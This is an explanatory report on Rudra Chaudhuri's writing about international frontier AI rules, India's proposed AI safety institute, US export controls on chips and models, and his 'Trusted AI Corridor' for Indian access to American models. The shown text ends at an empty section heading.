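# Rudra Chaudhuri on the Global South and Frontier AI Regulation

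## Who is Rudra Chaudhuri, and which AI rules does he write about?

Rudra Chaudhuri is a historian of India's relations with the United States and a vice president of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. Since 2024 he has written about international rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. He writes about how these rules affect India and other countries of the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. His main concern is that India should be able to use the best American models. He also wants India to design its own AI institutions instead of copying British or American ones.

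Chaudhuri came to AI regulation from diplomatic history. His Carnegie Endowment profile, *Rudra Chaudhuri*, lists a doctorate in war studies from King's College London, where he held lectureships from 2009 to 2022, and a book on India and the United States since 1947, *Forged in Crisis* (2013). From 2018 he led Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Carnegie named his successor on 3 February 2026 (*Anit Mukherjee Joins Carnegie India as Director*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Indian news agency ANI described Chaudhuri as a vice president of the Observer Research Foundation (*India AI Impact Summit draws youth engagement and calls for balanced regulation*, 2026).

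At Carnegie India, Chaudhuri convened the Global Technology Summit, which the centre ran jointly with India's Ministry of External Affairs. In the programme, *2025 Global Technology Summit* (2025), he interviews the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, and Tarun Chhabra, a former technology official at the US National Security Council. He then chairs a panel that includes an official from India's IT ministry, a Meta vice president and the head of the American chip industry's trade association. He is well placed to know what officials and companies think, but he mostly reports their views without naming them, and many of them have a stake in the rules under discussion.

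### The four texts

He makes most of his arguments on this subject in four short pieces. None is a research study, and the share of the wording that is his own varies a good deal among them.

The first, *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024), was published on 17 September 2024. In it, Chaudhuri offered what he called "a set of loose thoughts" on what an Indian AI safety institute might look like. He wrote the commentary alone, drawing on conversations with people in industry, government and civil society. He separates his own proposal from theirs fairly clearly, with phrases such as "as far as I can discern".

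*The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 22 April 2025) summarises a "Track 1.5" meeting, the diplomatic term for talks that mix officials with outsiders. TRUST is a technology partnership that Narendra Modi and Donald Trump announced in February 2025. The paper covers American limits on chip sales, electricity for data centres, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Many of its points are participants' views, and the text often marks them as such ("it was suggested", "there was general agreement"), so it is weak evidence for what Chaudhuri would have proposed had he written alone.

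The third is a news agency interview of 11 December 2025, ANI's *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025). The phrase "fear-driven" is the reporter's and appears in none of the direct quotations. In those quotations, Chaudhuri mostly describes the Indian government's position. He calls it "pro-innovation" and does not think the government wants to regulate AI while the technology is still developing, though he expects some regulation eventually.

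Chaudhuri (2026) made his own case most fully in *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, an essay first published on ORF's site on 18 May 2026. He asked how India could get access to models like Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic had announced the previous month. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic had let only a few dozen enterprises in the United States use it. Chaudhuri proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor", a framework of assurances between the Indian and American governments under which American firms could share their most capable models with India. He expected the main American worry to be distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

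The fifth and newest item is a minor one, an interview he gave to ANI on 4 December 2026. He said India would become the "impact centre" for AI, where the technology reaches farmers, teachers and companies at scale, and that models would eventually become commodities. The interview appears in Webindia123's *India poised to become global model for large-scale AI adoption* (2026). His view of models here is slightly at odds with the May essay, which described getting the most advanced ones as urgent.

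### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

These texts discuss the voluntary declarations made at a series of international summits and American export controls, which are law.

The summits began at Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023. The first one focused on catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, for example through cyberattacks, weapons or loss of human control. Cuéllar (2023) reports in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that 28 governments, including India, Brazil and Indonesia, joined leading companies in a commitment to test advanced models before release. They also backed a panel of scientists under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to report on the evidence. Cuéllar, who is president of the Carnegie Endowment, called the result a major diplomatic breakthrough, but he was not a neutral judge, because his staff had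 helped the British prepare the summit. He also reports that even at Bletchley some delegates wanted to discuss technology transfer and whether people in developing countries would share in the benefits. Few disputed that this was important, but there was a lot of argument about how to do it.

Later hosts gave such questions more room, and the summits' names changed accordingly, from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India collection, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted how often each final declaration refers to AI safety.

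| Summit | Who endorsed the declaration | References to "AI safety" |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; not India | 14 |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nearly 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; not the US or UK | 6 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 0 |

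A word count is a crude measure, and the New Delhi text does mention "secure and trusted AI", but the direction is plain enough, and India was not solely responsible for the change. At Paris, the American vice president complained that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation. Britain declined to sign for nearly the opposite reason, because it thought the statement did too little about national security. Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration on spreading the benefits of AI, as did China and Russia. Singh and colleagues consider this a success for India in balancing different approaches. A less generous reading is that a voluntary text without the disputed word was easier to sign. The summit series moves to Geneva in 2027.

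### The safety institutes

The Bletchley summit also led to AI safety institutes, the institutions that Chaudhuri wrote about first. These state-backed bodies test AI models and study their risks. Britain and the United States each announced one around the time of the summit, and at Seoul the ten countries and the EU agreed to link such institutes in an international network. India attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse the declaration, so it was initially outside the group.

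In 2024, Chaudhuri reported that some experts thought the network might end up setting global standards for AI safety, while others expected at most a set of shared norms that national regulators would feel obliged to consider. He did not choose between these views, but he concluded that either way the network would shape the world's approach to some degree, which gives countries outside it a reason to care. He also noted that there was no single model to copy: the British institute was a directorate inside government, the American one concentrated on standards, and Singapore's was based in a research university. He suggested a different type of body for India, built around capacity building, which means giving countries the skills, institutions and equipment to build, test and govern AI themselves.

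The network he described has since changed. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singh and colleagues write that these bodies now seek voluntary commitments from companies, help set standards, and test models for national-security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and that they work less on bias than before.

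By May 2026 there was also a more practical reason to want an institute. Chaudhuri observed that the British institute was the only organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview. Companies may be willing to show a dangerous model to an institute that can test it competently. But this is a single case, and Britain's close alliance with the United States may have counted for more.

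### American controls on chips and models

Much of Chaudhuri's later writing is about export controls because, unlike summit declarations, they are legally binding. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need a licence before they are exported, and a company that ships a controlled chip without one breaks American law.

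Since October 2022 the bureau has restricted exports of advanced chips to limit Chinese companies' access to compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the system to most of the world with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and capped chip sales to many of them, including India. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but most of it stayed on the books until a new regulation removed it on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

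The new regulation has a narrower purpose, which according to BIS (2026) is to stop companies getting around existing restrictions by renting American computing power in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies significant compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the end user is a qualifying American-owned company. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) quotes the rule's stated reason, "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

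India is not one of the five, though an Indian data centre with large Chinese customers would still fall under the first requirement. Four of the five are developing countries. American chip policy therefore treats the Global South unevenly, and an arrangement that suits India may not help Brazil or Indonesia.

Export controls on the models themselves are newer and have a weaker legal basis. In his May 2026 essay, Chaudhuri wrote that nothing yet stopped American firms from sharing their models abroad, but that export officials would eventually take an interest. Within four weeks, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, in any country, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department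 exempted certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it had approval to supply some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the order unprecedented and raised two doubts about it. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also counted remote use of a model as an export, although BIS stated in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred.

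DW reported that the department lifted the controls about three weeks after the order, and that Anthropic said Fable 5 would be available globally the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirming that exports of the two models no longer needed a licence. The November regulation then deleted the export classification for model weights that the Diffusion Rule had created, so there is now less written law on the export of models than there was in 2025. But foreign users have also seen that one letter to one company can cut them off overnight, whether their country is friendly or hostile.

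### Bills in Congress and the EU's AI Act

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. As of 4 December 2026, it had three serious proposals before it, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on release, requiring developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. Meanwhile, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

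The sponsors' public statements give little sign that any of these bills would set terms for users abroad, which is the question that matters for Chaudhuri's argument. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that when Representative Jay Obernolte introduced an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act in July, he said it aimed to protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States in the lead. A bill could still contain a clause on foreign access that its sponsor did not list among its aims. Even without one, an approval requirement like MONITOR's would affect Indian users indirectly, because a model that Washington keeps off the US market is unlikely to be sold in India.

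A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would affect foreign users more directly. It has passed the House and would give BIS explicit power to control remote use of American technology, a power BIS assumed in June.

The European Union's legislation goes further than that of the United States. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them, inform the businesses that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Chaudhuri does not mention the Act in any of the four texts or in the December 2026 interview. Europe appears in them mainly as a participant in summits and a likely early recipient of American models.

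## What place does he want for developing countries in international AI safety work?

Chaudhuri wants India to host engineers from developing countries so they can build AI for their own needs. His September 2024 essay, which sets out the idea, contains no plan for giving developing countries votes or seats in the bodies that write safety norms, although some of the people he spoke to wanted an Indian institute for roughly that reason.

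### The case for an Indian institute, and the doubts

If the network of safety institutes influences AI rules around the world, as Chaudhuri expected, a country outside it will live under norms it did not help shape. India had some involvement. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) essay from the previous month notes that India took part in a separate ministerial statement at Seoul, and treats this as a sign of political interest in a national institute.

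Chaudhuri found Indian opinion split. Supporters thought an institute built on India's terms could encourage other developing countries to follow, which would help stop richer Northern countries from dominating the process. They thought it could also help test AI systems, which the government did not necessarily have the skills to do. They hoped it would be a "necessary bridge between the North and the South".

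Sceptics in industry and policymaking feared that an institute would become one more office for companies to deal with, when India already had plenty of ministries with views on AI regulation. Some asked whether India was only considering the idea because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri thought much of this scepticism came from seeing the existing institutes as rule-making bodies, though Singapore's university-based institute hardly fits that description.

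Both concerns remained two years later. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world. The same week, Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026) reported that industry experts wanted a framework suited to India's languages and its focus on applications.

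The United States and China might now write the norms, since their presidents agreed in late September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. In Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the Indian government's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, argued that the two powers should not settle safety rules without India, "one of the leaders of Global South", and other countries. It is unclear whether an Indian safety institute would get India into such talks.

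### Compute and safety in the 2023 declaration

Chaudhuri also reports the view that access to compute is at least as important as safety. It comes from people who negotiated a 2023 declaration by the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an alliance of 29 countries that India was about to lead. They told him that Britain and the United States were still focused on safety and risk. He neither disputes nor endorses their ranking.

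GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* does not rank access to computing resources against safety. The ministers acknowledged the need for "equitable access to resources" and backed India's plan to promote projects on access to computing, datasets and software. They also listed risks such as disinformation, unemployment and threats to human rights, and called for risk management frameworks in the same sentence as skills and infrastructure. Chaudhuri presents the passages on resources as critical for the Global South. The declaration never uses the phrase "Global South", though it mentions low and middle-income countries, and its sentence on equitable access is about societies in general. The declaration is good evidence that compute was on the agenda, but weak evidence that governments thought it mattered as much as safety.

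GPAI has since entered an "integrated partnership" with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Members of both now take part on an equal footing, according to GPAI (2024).

### A laboratory instead of a regulator

Chaudhuri's proposal tries to satisfy both sides of the Indian debate. India would create a centre with international reach, while ministries would remain responsible for regulating AI. India need not call the centre an institute. He imagined it at a leading technology university or an incubator for socially useful projects, with links to existing groups working on different aspects of AI.

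The centre would offer laboratories to people from around the world who work on problems such as farming, water and health. Chaudhuri wrote that technologists "from Kenya and Nauru could work in India" alongside Germans and Americans. They would have computing power at a fraction of what India's national AI programme spends. They could also customise open-source language models with data from India and countries with similar conditions, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. He says the Indian government has done this before in health and biotechnology, and philanthropists have paid for similar spaces, but he names no examples and gives no budget.

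Chaudhuri's plan for an Indian centre is more about making AI useful than making it safe. He says the centre should meet the safety needs in the Bletchley Declaration, but none of the activities he lists involves testing models for dangerous abilities. Building applications can still teach engineers something about safety, since an AI farming adviser that recommends the wrong pesticide dose in a poorly supported language can do harm. But much of the British and American institutes' influence comes from testing models and working on standards, and an Indian centre without testers would probably have little say among them.

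### The "third way"

Chaudhuri's precedent is India's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems the state has built for identity, payments and data exchange. He calls it a "third way", an alternative to the American and European approaches, because India wrote privacy principles into the technology instead of relying on regulation. A privacy law punishes companies after they misuse personal data, whereas under India's "techno-legal" approach the software should block forbidden uses. In October 2026 the IT ministry applied the idea to AI in a handbook on sharing data for training models while protecting privacy, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026).

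The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, sees the record of these systems as a warning. It argues that automated decisions have excluded people from welfare benefits with little accountability, and that Google Pay and the Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate India's open payments system. It is also unclear how far the approach applies to AI safety. A payments system can block an unauthorised transfer, but nobody yet has a reliable way to build a comparable rule into a language model.

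The government still plans to regulate AI along these lines. On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised to release a consultation paper within a month as the foundation of a techno-legal framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). The paper is late, and the ministry attributes the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

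### What India has built

India decided to set up the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which on paper resembles Chaudhuri's proposal in several ways. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes a hub-and-spoke design, in which universities, research institutes and companies join a central hub and do research on Indian datasets. IndiaAI adds that the institute should find approaches to safety "relevant to the developing world". Each partner sets up its own "cell", according to a 2025 call for partners that fundsforNGOs reprinted. Officials did not necessarily take the design from Chaudhuri, since he was himself drawing on conversations with people in government. The institute is meant to study safety, while his centre would mostly build applications.

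Progress has been slow. In October 2026, Shrivastava told an industry conference that the Mission's safety programme had 13 projects in place and that more would follow the institute's "formal constitution", which evidently had not yet happened. Business Standard also quotes Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complaining that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", meaning a standard test for comparing models.

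India has done more about computing power. Bean, in *Impact, Development, and Deployment*, reports that the government offers 38,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, at low rates as a public good, and plans to add 20,000. In *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg 2026), Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian official, put the pool at nearly 40,000 chips, open to researchers and startups, and said the Mission was also supporting more than 13,000 students. This is close to the cheap compute that Chaudhuri wanted, but Garg presented it as part of a domestic programme with lessons for other countries, and did not mention foreign engineers using it.

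The government has gone beyond customising open models. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports the November launch of a family of models that an Indian company developed with the Mission's backing.

The nearest equivalent to the international part of Chaudhuri's idea was at the New Delhi summit of February 2026. Garg chaired a working group there on AI resources, with co-chairs from Egypt and Kenya. More than 30 countries took part. He said the group began with the constraints that developing countries described, such as a lack of compute and dependence on foreign infrastructure. It produced a charter on sharing AI resources, which the summit declaration mentions, and a plan for an online platform. Garg called the platform "a kind of bridge" to datasets, tools and expertise, so that each country does not have to develop everything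 itself. When Singh and Garg spoke, the group had not settled the platform's architecture, first uses, data-sharing rules or funding.

AI companies also made voluntary commitments at New Delhi to share anonymised findings on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures. The second commitment is the closest the summit came to the kind of safety work an Indian institute could do well, because India has many languages and people who can judge models' answers in them. The companies are supposed to report their progress through an existing voluntary framework.

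A policy brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, praises the summit for putting their concerns at the centre of the discussion, but considers the United Nations the most viable route from here. The General Assembly has approved the 40 members of a UN scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, and the Secretary-General has called for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable compute in developing countries. Chaudhuri's essay does not discuss the UN, where developing countries have a formal vote that they would not get from an Indian laboratory or a network of safety institutes.

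### Sixteen million farmers

Chaudhuri favours practical uses of AI. In December 2025 he told ANI that 16 million Indian farmers were getting AI guidance on crop decisions in 19 or 20 languages. NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* estimates that India has 110 million land-owning farmers, so his figure would be about one in seven of them. ANI does not name the programme, and none of the obvious candidates fits.

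The largest is a government pilot that sent forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38.8 million farmers, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026). But it used only five languages, according to TelecomTalk's *Indian Government Deploys AI Technologies to Boost Farm Productivity and Support Farmers*. The government's Kisan e-Mitra chatbot works in 11 languages, but by December 2025 it had answered 9.3 million queries, fewer than one for each farmer in Chaudhuri's figure. FarmerChat, a private adviser, has about a million Indian users and also works in five languages, according to Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users*. Bharat-VISTAAR, the national AI adviser, launched only in 2026. Chaudhuri may have been adding several programmes together, or the agency may have misreported the numbers.

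Some evidence suggests that such advice has an effect. The Press Information Bureau reports that in a survey in two states, between 31% and 52% of farmers changed their decisions after receiving the monsoon forecasts. This shows that many farmers used the forecasts, but not that they earned more. The World Economic Forum reports stronger results from Saagu Baagu, a project with about 7,000 chilli farmers in the state of Telangana. It says yields rose by 21% per acre and income by about $800 per acre in each crop cycle. But the Forum helped launch that project, and results from an intensive scheme for 7,000 farmers are weak evidence of what a text message does for millions.

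### Who speaks for the Global South?

The monsoon forecasts also illustrate the main objection to India's claim to lead. Several critics doubt that India can represent the Global South while it depends so heavily on American companies, and the forecasts rely on NeuralGCM, a Google Research model, as Digital Watch's *AI forecasts help millions of Indian farmers* explains. Before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute asked whether Indian start-ups would ever be more than "barnacles on the hull" of these firms. Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, made a similar point to Kalia in *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*. They said that India once limited sending data abroad, but that its recent trade positions are close to what the large technology companies want.

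In *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, an article for the website 9DASHLINE, Mishra (2026) compares India with Brazil. The two countries signed an agreement at the summit, but Brazil wants rights-based regulation and clear obligations for large technology companies, while India sees those companies as essential infrastructure. Mishra calls the summit a lost opportunity to build an alliance of developing countries, though he accepts that India has reasons to keep many partners.

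Sinha (2025) is more suspicious of the motives. In *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit*, he argues that talk of access and innovation lets the Indian government avoid scrutiny of how loosely it regulates AI in areas such as healthcare and facial recognition. He also lists the Carnegie Endowment among the organisations that helped India promote its digital public infrastructure during its G20 presidency. Chaudhuri ran Carnegie's Indian centre at the time, so he is not a detached observer when he praises the "third way".

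The critics are right about the dependence, but most developing countries depend on the same companies.

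## How does he think India should get American chips and frontier models?

Chaudhuri expects India to depend on American chips and models for some time, and he wants the two governments to agree on terms that make the supply reliable. For chips, he and Amlan Mohanty relayed a list of suggested changes to American export rules. For models, his own proposal is the Trusted AI Corridor. In both cases, the argument is that American companies will lose business in India if Washington refuses.

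### Chips under the Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule let eighteen countries buy American AI chips without a cap. Bhandari (2026) explains in *Build, Not Buy*, an essay for Carnegie India, that these countries held most of the world's AI data-centre capacity and were either close American allies or established chip-making hubs. The rule put India in the second tier, where buyers faced a cumulative limit and could go well beyond it only if their government gave Washington assurances.

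The limit for India was 50,000 GPUs. Chaudhuri and Mohanty quote an unnamed executive from an American chip company who expected Indian demand to pass it soon. Because the rule counted processing power, the limit was lower for stronger chips. It was roughly 17,000 for the next-generation chips that companies want for AI agents and for serving large numbers of users.

A separate limit barred American cloud companies from putting more than 7% of their AI computing capacity in any one country outside the top tier. This threatened the plans of companies that already had large operations in India.

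A chip seller has an interest in higher caps, but India's plans also supported the case for raising them. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India announced a target of 100,000 GPUs for its sovereign computing capacity by the end of the year, according to Singh and colleagues. That is twice the cap, although the rule may not have covered some of those chips. But Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* reported in October 2026 that India was building compute faster than it could use it, and that much of its domestic capacity stood idle despite subsidised prices. The caps probably mattered more to the American companies building in India than to Indian developers.

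### The remedies, and what replaced the rule

The people at the April 2025 meeting, which the paper summarises, wanted the rule changed, not abolished. They accepted its aims of stopping chip smuggling and keeping adversaries from moving their AI training to third countries. They wanted Washington to set each country's cap by its population, AI use and "friendliness" to the United States. They also wanted simpler paperwork, since most of the companies involved already had safeguards.

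Many of them felt strongly that export controls should not cover open-weight models at all. Indian developers were already adapting such models with their own data, and a promise from Washington not to restrict them would encourage developers to build on American models instead of "untrusted but accessible" alternatives.

The proposed formula for caps would suit India well, because it has the world's largest population, many AI users and good relations with Washington. It would do less for a country like Nigeria, which has a large population but uses less AI. Adoption is low in many poor countries partly because they lack compute, so basing caps on adoption would leave the countries that most need help with the lowest caps.

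India also had its own obstacles to remove. Participants complained about unreliable electricity, slow approvals, taxes and draft rules on keeping data inside the country. Some suggested small nuclear reactors for data centres, but these would take six or seven years.

No new set of country caps replaced the Diffusion Rule. In a December 2025 interview with ANI, Chaudhuri was cautiously optimistic about a framework the Trump administration was considering. The old rule remained legally unsettled well into 2026. Bhandari reported in July that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, did not consider the withdrawal formally complete because the administration had not submitted it to Congress. The regulation of 19 November removed the rule, and the narrower licence requirements that replaced it do not name India. India therefore avoided the caps without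 needing the formula, and a future administration would have to write a new rule to bring them back.

India has also moved closer to Washington on supply chains. On the last day of the New Delhi summit, it signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration concerned mainly with semiconductors (Bhandari, *India Signs the Pax Silica*, 2026). In November it joined another declaration on chips, minerals, energy and manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

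### The Trusted AI Corridor

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to about forty organisations, by Bhandari's count, none of them Indian. India's finance minister called the challenge from Mythos "unprecedented", and the government began talks with Anthropic. Chaudhuri cites reports that the White House had stopped the company from sharing the model more widely.

In his essay the following month, Chaudhuri predicted a queue, with Japan, South Korea, Britain, the European Commission, Germany, France, Australia and New Zealand near the front. Many already have procedures for assuring Washington that they will protect controlled technology, and officials could adapt these for AI models. India is not a treaty ally and would have to negotiate new procedures. Chaudhuri wanted the two governments and the AI companies to develop these together as the basis of the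 corridor.

He uses earlier negotiations to show how hard this would be. India and the United States spent 2005 to 2008 negotiating an agreement on civilian nuclear trade, and more recently India needed American export waivers for jet engines and drones. Supporters of India inside the US government had to win over one department after another, and they finally succeeded because of pressure from the White House. These cases suggest that a country outside the American alliance system can get protected technology, but that it can take years. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so a corridor that approved models one at a time would always be late. It would have to approve users or uses in advance.

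The essay leaves most of the details open. Chaudhuri says that India may have to adjust its regulations, but he doesn't say who would check how Indians used a model, whether private companies would get the same access as the government, or what would happen if Washington changed its mind.

Chaudhuri is more specific about why the United States should agree. Microsoft and Google had invested more than $30 billion in India in eight months, and companies announced $200 billion in commitments at the New Delhi summit. American policy is to spread American AI abroad so that other countries rely less on China's. If Indians cannot use the best models from companies that are expanding in their country, he expects the government to make market access harder and look for alternatives. He comes close to a threat when he adds that governments know how to use regulation as leverage.

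How much leverage this gives India is hard to judge. Rhodium Group considers India central to the American strategy for exporting AI, which supports him. But India made up only 5.8% of Anthropic's customer base in 2025, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) in *Explained*. The same article reports that Mohanty, Chaudhuri's co-author on the chip paper, became Anthropic's head of policy in India in April 2026. Kapoor and Zutshi argue that the size of the market makes little difference, because Anthropic has to obey the White House however many Indians pay for its models. Using this leverage would also hurt India by driving away investment it wants.

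### Chinese and Indian models as substitutes

Chaudhuri puts comparable Chinese models between seven and eighteen months behind American ones. He would be wary of proprietary Chinese models even if India could test them independently. India and China share a long, disputed and heavily militarised border, and he thinks it would be close to reckless to use such a model to look for security flaws in Indian systems.

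He is less definite about Chinese open-weight models, and reports three views without saying who is right. Technical experts think the models can be made safe for wide use, strategists generally dislike the idea, and developers care about what the models can do rather than the politics.

Low cost is part of Chinese models' appeal. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training its R1 reasoning model, compared with the hundreds of millions that American companies reportedly spend. DeepSeek's figure understates the full cost because it leaves out the base model from which the company made R1.

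Open-weight models have another advantage that the May essay does not discuss: nobody in Washington or Beijing can switch off a copy that an Indian company has already downloaded. When Anthropic shut down its best models in June, the start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, and Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. For a farming adviser, a slightly older model that always works may be better than the best model if access to the best one can disappear overnight. The older model is a worse choice for a bank that has to find flaws in its software before an attacker with a stronger model does.

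Chaudhuri describes a small but growing set of Indian models that are becoming more capable. Until they can replace the Chinese open models and at least some American ones, he thinks India has little choice but to use American models through APIs, which let developers send requests to a model on a company's servers.

### What happened after the essay

Within about three weeks of the essay, a small, undisclosed group of Indian organisations got Mythos Preview, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. They received it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. In the same week, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which PSUWatch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant* describes as a limited version of Mythos. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker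 model. For a few days, ordinary Indian developers could use one of the most capable models in the world on much the same terms as Americans, even though no corridor existed.

The American order of 12 June and the worldwide shutdown came next. Chaudhuri had been right that export officials would take an interest, but his idea of a queue did not match what they did. The order covered foreigners of every nationality, so British and Indian users lost access at the same time.

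India responded by asking for something like the assurances he had proposed. On 25 June S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said in Washington that India could not have "abrupt cutoffs" in a technology it meant to rely on. He understood from American officials that trusted partners would keep their access, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). This is the Indian side's account of a conversation, not a signed framework. Five days later, ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026) reported that Washington was still working out its approvals process and wanted some restrictions in place before models spread widely.

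The controls ended about three weeks after the order, but the Indian government still did not have Mythos. In July the government's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, was using other models to test software, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). The article says these models offered 60 to 70% of Mythos's capability, but it is hard to know what that percentage measures.

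CERT-In had access to the model by early November, nearly seven months after Anthropic announced it. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* quoted ministry sources as saying that the agency would start slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. It also invited organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model without all of those restrictions.

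Chaudhuri warned that without a corridor India would remain "perennially reliant on second-best options". So far this looks too pessimistic, since Indians can buy Fable 5.2 like anyone else and the government has Mythos. The June shutdown is a better reason for a corridor than the one he stressed, because India could get the models without a corridor but has no guarantee of keeping them. A guarantee will matter more as the state comes to depend on the models. Anthropic plans a laboratory in India whose first projects could include government portals, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026).

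### Countries without India's market

The May essay argues for India alone, and most of its reasoning does not apply to poorer countries. Kenya and Nauru, whose engineers Chaudhuri wanted to host in 2024, cannot offer Washington hundreds of billions of dollars in investment opportunities, and their threats to restrict American companies would have little effect. If access depends on bilateral bargains, such countries will be among the last to get it.

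Other countries might still gain indirectly. He notes that no templates exist for sharing American frontier models, and an agreement with India could become one for countries outside the American alliance system. Indian companies might also sell services built on American models abroad. But an agreement meant to prevent leaks and distillation would probably limit how far India could share its access.

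In *Distillation Under TRUST*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Thakker (2026) gives the rest of the Global South a larger part. He warns that Chinese open-weight models are winning in those countries, and proposes a US–India corridor for distilling and spreading models to compete with them. Chaudhuri treats distillation as what Washington fears, whereas Thakker would make authorised distillation the purpose of the arrangement. Poorer countries could end up with more models to choose from, though the plan is mainly meant to compete with China.

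For now, general releases such as Fable 5.2 probably help these countries more than a corridor would, because they require no diplomacy. But users still have to be able to afford them, and they have even less protection than Indians if access is suddenly cut off.

### Building instead of buying

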